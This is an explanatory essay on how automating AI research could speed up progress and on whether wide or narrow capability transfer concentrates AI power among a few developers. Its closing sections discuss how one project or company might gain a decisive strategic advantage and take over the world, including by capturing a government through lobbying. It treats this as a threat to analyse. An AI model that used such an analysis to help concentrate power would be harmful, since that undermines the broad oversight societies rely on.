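Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Automated research accelerates only if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. The research organisation Forethought illustrates this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers.

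If three successive doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If that pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months, although physical limits would prevent this.

Forethought measures returns by *r*, the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Aghion and colleagues' model of self-improving AI has an equivalent condition, which depends on whether past progress makes the next improvement proportionally faster.

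Evidence on *r* comes from how much research past improvements took. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

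These figures mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining and entirely new capabilities. Forethought allowed for both and estimated a range of about 1 to 4, which it then reduced to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips. Past researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress credited to their work may have come from running more and larger experiments. The added computing power also let them look for methods that only work at a new scale. Tadepalli's model of research, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, implies a similar reduction if compute for experiments stays the same.

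The final range is too wide to settle the question. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and that *r* stays constant.

| Returns (*r*) | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

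A takeoff can be fast by most people's standards without accelerating, because progress can be rapid at the start even when returns are below 1. Forethought expects that a developer able to automate all of its research could soon run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

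Fixed compute is probably the most serious obstacle to high returns. Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can often replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But small experiments are less useful for methods that work only at large scale.

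Training a new model can also take months, however quickly researchers think of improvements. But developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain would let them train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Training time would then delay an acceleration but not necessarily prevent it.

Aghion and colleagues raise the more basic possibility that good ideas are running out. An AI researcher may know far more than any person, but that would not change which ideas there are to find. Economists have found that it takes more and more researchers to keep improving particular products at the same rate.

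*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that this evidence is inconclusive, because companies can replace a product that has become too hard to improve with a new one that has more room for improvement. Returns could then diminish for each product but more slowly overall. Similarly, a developer that has got most of what it can from one training method may be able to switch to another, so studies of a single method could underestimate the returns.

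No measurement rules out either acceleration or a slowdown, and progress could shift from one to the other. Forethought expects *r* to fall eventually, because there must be some limit to what software can do with a fixed number of chips. An acceleration that began soon after AI automated research could therefore end after a few doublings or continue for many.

### Narrow transfer and a sudden takeoff

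Wide transfer does not always make takeoff more sudden. If AI research depends on several kinds of work, and AI masters them one at a time, most of the acceleration may come when it masters the last one.

Suppose research has five equally necessary parts, and after five years AI is 100 times as fast as people at all of them. With narrow transfer, AI goes from useless to 100 times human speed at one more part each year. With wide transfer, it gets about 2.5 times faster at all five parts each year. The table gives the overall speed of research, calculated as a harmonic mean.

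| Year | Wide transfer | Narrow transfer, researchers stay in their jobs | Narrow transfer, researchers move to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 4.8 | 21 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With wide transfer, research speeds up at a steady rate and is faster in every year before the last than it would be with narrow transfer. If transfer is narrow and staff don't move, research becomes only about five times as fast over the first four years, then speeds up by another factor of 21 in the fifth.

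The jump is much smaller if researchers can move to the work that AI can't yet do. How easily they can move depends on how specialized their skills are. An engineer who used to monitor training runs may not be much good at choosing research questions, in which case the real path would be somewhere between the last two columns.

The example also assumes that AI masters each part within a year. If it improved gradually at the last part, research would speed up gradually too. But automating the last part would be extremely valuable, so developers would probably direct most of their people and chips at it. That could shorten the wait and make the final jump steeper.

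Whether narrow transfer counts as a slow or a fast takeoff depends partly on the starting point. Davidson measures capabilities takeoff from when AI can do 20% of tasks to when it can do all of them. Applied to the five parts of research, this measure gives a takeoff of four years with narrow transfer, but almost no time with wide transfer, because AI then overtakes people at all five parts at about the same time. Someone who starts counting only when AI can match people at everything would reach the opposite conclusion. With narrow transfer, AI would already be far better than people at four of the five parts by then, and very little of the takeoff would be left.

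The difference also affects how much warning people would get. In the third column, the overall pace of research would improve only modestly for four years, giving little sign of what was about to happen. People who tracked each part separately would know by then that only one was left.

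## What transfer implies for concentration

Fast progress could leave AI capability in many hands or in few. *Concentration* is the degree to which a few organisations hold AI capability, or the income and power that come from it. The argument that wide transfer increases concentration goes as follows:

1. One general model can serve many markets.
2. A leading general model has a large fixed cost, meaning a cost that does not depend on how much people use it.
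3. Rivals cannot copy the model cheaply.
4. Therefore only a few developers can survive, and they dominate most markets that use AI.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. A developer whose expensive model worked only in law might dominate law but nothing else. If rivals could copy a general model for almost nothing, its developer would not dominate anything for long.

### Many services or one model

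*Economies of scope* are savings from producing several things together. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* gives a deliberately extreme example in which automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but 100 tasks would cost $100 trillion separately and about $1.1 trillion with the general model.

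More generally, one model is cheaper if the number of domains it serves is greater than

cost of the general model ÷ (cost of one specialised model − cost of adapting the general model)

Suppose a general model costs $10 billion and a specialised model for one domain costs $500 million. If transfer is wide and adapting the general model to each domain costs $50 million, it is cheaper than building separate specialised models once it serves 23 domains. If transfer is narrow and adaptation costs $400 million, it has to serve more than 100 domains to be cheaper.

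In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services. Each would do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, and some would develop new services when people needed them. Together they could do everything a single general system could, but no one service would need every skill. A translation service might need to know a lot about the world, but not how to build other AI systems.

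Hanson supports this view in *How Lumpy AI Services?* by comparing it to a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Firms tend to make things themselves when the work needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, buying is usually more efficient. Hanson says most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow into the few giant monopolies that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce. He thinks people who expect one AI system to absorb all the others are making a similar mistake.

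By this reasoning, a hospital could buy transcription from one company and scan analysis from another, because each service produces a report the staff can use. Software development is harder to divide this way, because a failed test may change the whole plan.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that most complex work divides neatly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he notes that while writing about Drexler's ideas he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and keep revising it, so one service could not easily have understood the ideas while another wrote about them. Ngo also argues that if many services need similar abilities, combining them would be more efficient. Hanson quotes another critic, Rohin Shah, who expected separate services to come first because they need less compute, but thought a single system would outperform them at most tasks once someone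 could build it.

The disagreement is partly about how much information is lost when one system passes work to another. If each hand-off loses 2% of the relevant information, about 82% remains after ten hand-offs. Specialists would have to be good enough to make up for that loss.

Drexler's critics have been largely right about training. General-purpose models have often beaten specialised ones, though usually with more compute. But Drexler was right that people would still want specialised systems, because a small model can be cheaper to run and sometimes better at a narrow job. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* combines the two views in a forecast that a few developers will supply expensive general models, which they or other companies will then adapt and shrink for particular uses.

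Even a world of separate services could be highly concentrated, because one company could own thousands of them. Drexler recognises that if progress accelerates steeply and depends on private tools, a leader could end up with most of the strongest capabilities. Individual services can also have economies of scale. Drexler notes that self-driving cars can pool their experience, so a company with a million cars would learn from 100 times as much driving as a company with 10,000. The larger company could dominate driving without having a model useful for anything else.

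### How many developers a market can support

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide a general model's costs into pretraining, adaptation for particular uses, and running the model. Pretraining is the largest fixed cost, while each use costs little. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and one cent per answer to run, a billion answers cost $1.01 each, but 100 billion cost only two cents each. A small developer therefore has a much higher average cost per answer than a large one with an equally good model.

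Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that spending on compute for leading models was growing about threefold a year. If that growth continues, a market of a given size will support fewer and fewer developers, though the market is growing too.

Suppose customers pay $120 billion a year above running costs, and each leading developer must spend $20 billion a year to keep up. The market can then support at most six developers. If the necessary spending triples, the maximum falls to four if the market doubles and rises to eight if the market quadruples. The actual number would probably be lower, because competition reduces what customers pay. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

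High fixed costs did not prevent entry in the early years. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in a comparison based on user preferences. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But the original GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, so most of the 16 had not caught up with the best models available.

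Rapid entry may also be temporary. Korinek and Vipra point out that many online platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few companies took over. Some of the causes of this consolidation are weaker in AI. A social network becomes more useful when friends join, but a ChatGPT user gains little from other people using ChatGPT. User data helps improve models, but it is not the main source of their quality, and extra data may help a lagging developer more than the leader if returns to data diminish quickly.

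Other causes of concentration are at least as strong. Users tend to stay with a product they know, and a developer with a better internal model can use it to build the next one. If improvements do not become too hard to find, using models this way could increase the leader's advantage until rivals cannot compete.

Concentration among suppliers may also matter. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI, according to one estimate from February 2024. A company that owned both a leading developer and a scarce input could refuse to supply other developers. But joint ownership also reduces the hold-up problem and can lower prices by removing one supplier's profit margin.

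### Who pays for a capability that rivals can copy

Becker's theory suggests that if every rival could copy a new AI capability immediately, competition would push its price down to the cost of running it, and the developer that created it would never recover the cost of development. Workers pay for their own general training by accepting lower wages, but AI developers can't recover their costs this way because models aren't paid wages.

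*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) discusses several reasons why companies might still pay to develop capabilities that rivals can copy. One is that copying takes time. Suppose a capability costs $600 million to develop and earns $100 million a month above running costs until rivals copy it. The developer breaks even if copying takes six months, but loses $300 million if it takes three.

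Another reason is that the developer may own something that the innovation makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and can profit from its own deposits even if other companies use the method. Meta had a similar reason to give away its Llama models. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta earned most of its money from advertising, so free models did not threaten its main business and could help people who made content for its platforms.

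Research also keeps a company's staff able to understand and use discoveries made elsewhere. Publishing it helps the company recruit, because researchers want to build a reputation.

Large developers may have the most reason to pay to find methods that everyone can copy. If a method saves 10% of compute, a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute saves $1 billion, while one that spends $1 billion saves $100 million. The larger developer might therefore pay several hundred million dollars to find the method even if it expected the smaller one to copy it at once. The spending is worthwhile only if competition does not force the larger developer to pass nearly all the saving on to customers. Easy copying could then spread capability widely while leaving most of the research to a few large companies.

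Developers can also make copying harder through secrecy, which can make a general capability specific in practice, much as wage compression does for workers' general skills. A training method might work just as well for a rival, but its inventor keeps the return as long as the rival cannot learn it.

| Restriction | What it makes harder | Likely cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing methods | Reproducing the training | Some researchers prefer to work elsewhere |
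| Renting out a model but keeping its weights | Running or modifying the model independently | Some customers want to run it on their own computers |
| Hiding the model's reasoning | Distillation | Users find it harder to check answers |
| Keeping the best model in-house | Almost any kind of copying | Lost sales |

Developers can also choose who gets access first. OpenAI gave some companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra note that this gave them an advantage over their competitors. If early access became much more valuable, concentration among AI developers could spread to the industries that use their models.

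Forcing developers to share would reduce concentration, but it might also reduce investment. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could require developers to disclose research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools, subject to safety concerns. Bostrom finds it unclear whether such rules would speed up or slow down progress, because they would make it harder to profit from new ideas but would also help researchers at different companies avoid duplicating work.

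### Market shares and open-weight models

According to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and Microsoft's products, which also used OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30%. Google had 7%.

A large market share did not bring a lasting technical lead. Ratings from November 2024 imply that users would prefer the top-ranked model (from OpenAI) to the fourth-ranked one (from Anthropic) only about 58% of the time.

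It did not bring monopoly prices either. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and Korinek and Vipra report that, according to many observers, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Prices that low could reflect intense competition, but they could also reflect the early years of a market that a few companies will eventually dominate.

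Open-weight models also limit what the leaders can charge, for example, if an open-weight model solves 70% of a customer's tasks at a tenth of the cost of a leading model.

A customer with a reliable way to detect failures could try the cheaper model first and send only the failed tasks to the leading one. If the average costs held for those tasks, the total would be

0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

of the cost of using the leading model for everything, with at least as many tasks solved. A weaker model can therefore take a lot of business from a stronger one. A cloud company may even gain from giving a model away if customers rent its computers to run it.

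Governments can change how easily rivals catch up. According to Korinek and Vipra, China has responded to US export controls by investing heavily in its own chip industry, including through a $47.5 billion fund. As of 2024, China still trailed the leading producers and depended partly on foreign suppliers.

Suppose export controls left a developer of open-weight models so short of chips that it released a new model every year instead of every six months. Its newest model would then be six months old on average, instead of three. Companies that relied on it would have to accept older technology, pay a leading developer, or switch to another open-weight model. Export controls could therefore increase concentration among the remaining developers unless other open-weight models replaced it.

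### A decisive lead from a gradual takeoff

Besides market share, concentration can take the form of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one group to take over the world if it chose to. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a gradual takeoff might be enough to produce such a lead, though many people had associated it with a sudden one.

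Kokotajlo assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. During the industrial era, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have conquered them. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of between about four months and three years might have the same effect. Companies often have leads of that length, and he thought leaks would not speed up nearly as much as technology. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

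The leading project could use everything that others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. It would then have more ideas available than any single rival, even if it discovered less than the rest of the world combined.

Critics replied that projects depend on others for chips, energy and private technology, and pay for these by selling what they have made. Suppose a secretive project spends $10 billion a year from its investors, while a competitor starts with $5 billion but doubles its budget every year by selling its technology. The competitor's budget equals the secretive project's after one year and is four times as large after three. Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies can support an unprofitable project for several years, which might be long enough. The critics' argument is therefore stronger if takeoff lasts a decade than if it lasts a year.

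The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose picture of a gradual takeoff Kokotajlo had used, thought a major country might pull ahead of the others in this way, but not a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to defeat a government in war if it could take control of it through lobbying and other political influence.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a more serious problem with his own argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If rivals gain 100 ideas a year, a project with 100 secret ideas is one year ahead. If they start to gain 1,000 a year, the same secrets put it only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

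He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides most of both cars' acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks. Public research is like the wind, so a project that produces only a small share of overall progress will find it very hard to keep a long lead as progress speeds up.

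Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain it. The correction matters less if leading developers stop publishing, because they then share less of their progress.

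### How speed changes the size of a lead

The effect of speed on concentration depends on whether a lead keeps the same length in time. If capability grows by a factor of *g* in each period and a rival is *d* periods behind, the gap is

gap = *g*ᵈ

The table compares three assumptions about a rival that is six months behind. Capability is measured by effective compute, which grows sixfold a year.

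| Growth in effective compute | Rival stays six months behind | Rival catches up to one month behind | Delay shrinks in proportion to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Sixfold a quarter | 36 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Sixfold a month | 47,000 times | 6 times | 2.4 times |

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests that a developer whose model is 100 times behind the leader's will have almost no market share. By that standard, a rival six months behind could stay in business at sixfold growth per year or per quarter, but not per month. If the rival's delay shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress, faster progress does not widen the gap.

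The truth is probably between those columns. AI could help rivals catch up by reproducing published methods and working out how a competitor's model behaves. But hiring staff, building data centres and obtaining export licences are unlikely to become 12 times as fast just because research does. Fast progress also gives the leader more reason to keep its best model in-house, since rivals could use that model to speed up their own research.

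Wide transfer makes any lead more important, because the leading organisation would be ahead in many domains at once. If transfer is narrow, other organisations still have things the leader needs, such as medical records or robots that collect data, and they can ask for access to its models in return.

Very large gaps may also be temporary. A 47,000-fold gap requires more than 15 doublings of effective compute within six months, most of which would have to come from better software. If software reached its limit after ten doublings, the gap could not exceed about 1,000-fold, and the rival would reach the same limit six months after the leader. The lead would then have lasting effects only if the leader used those months to gain something that rivals could not copy, such as control over the supply of chips.
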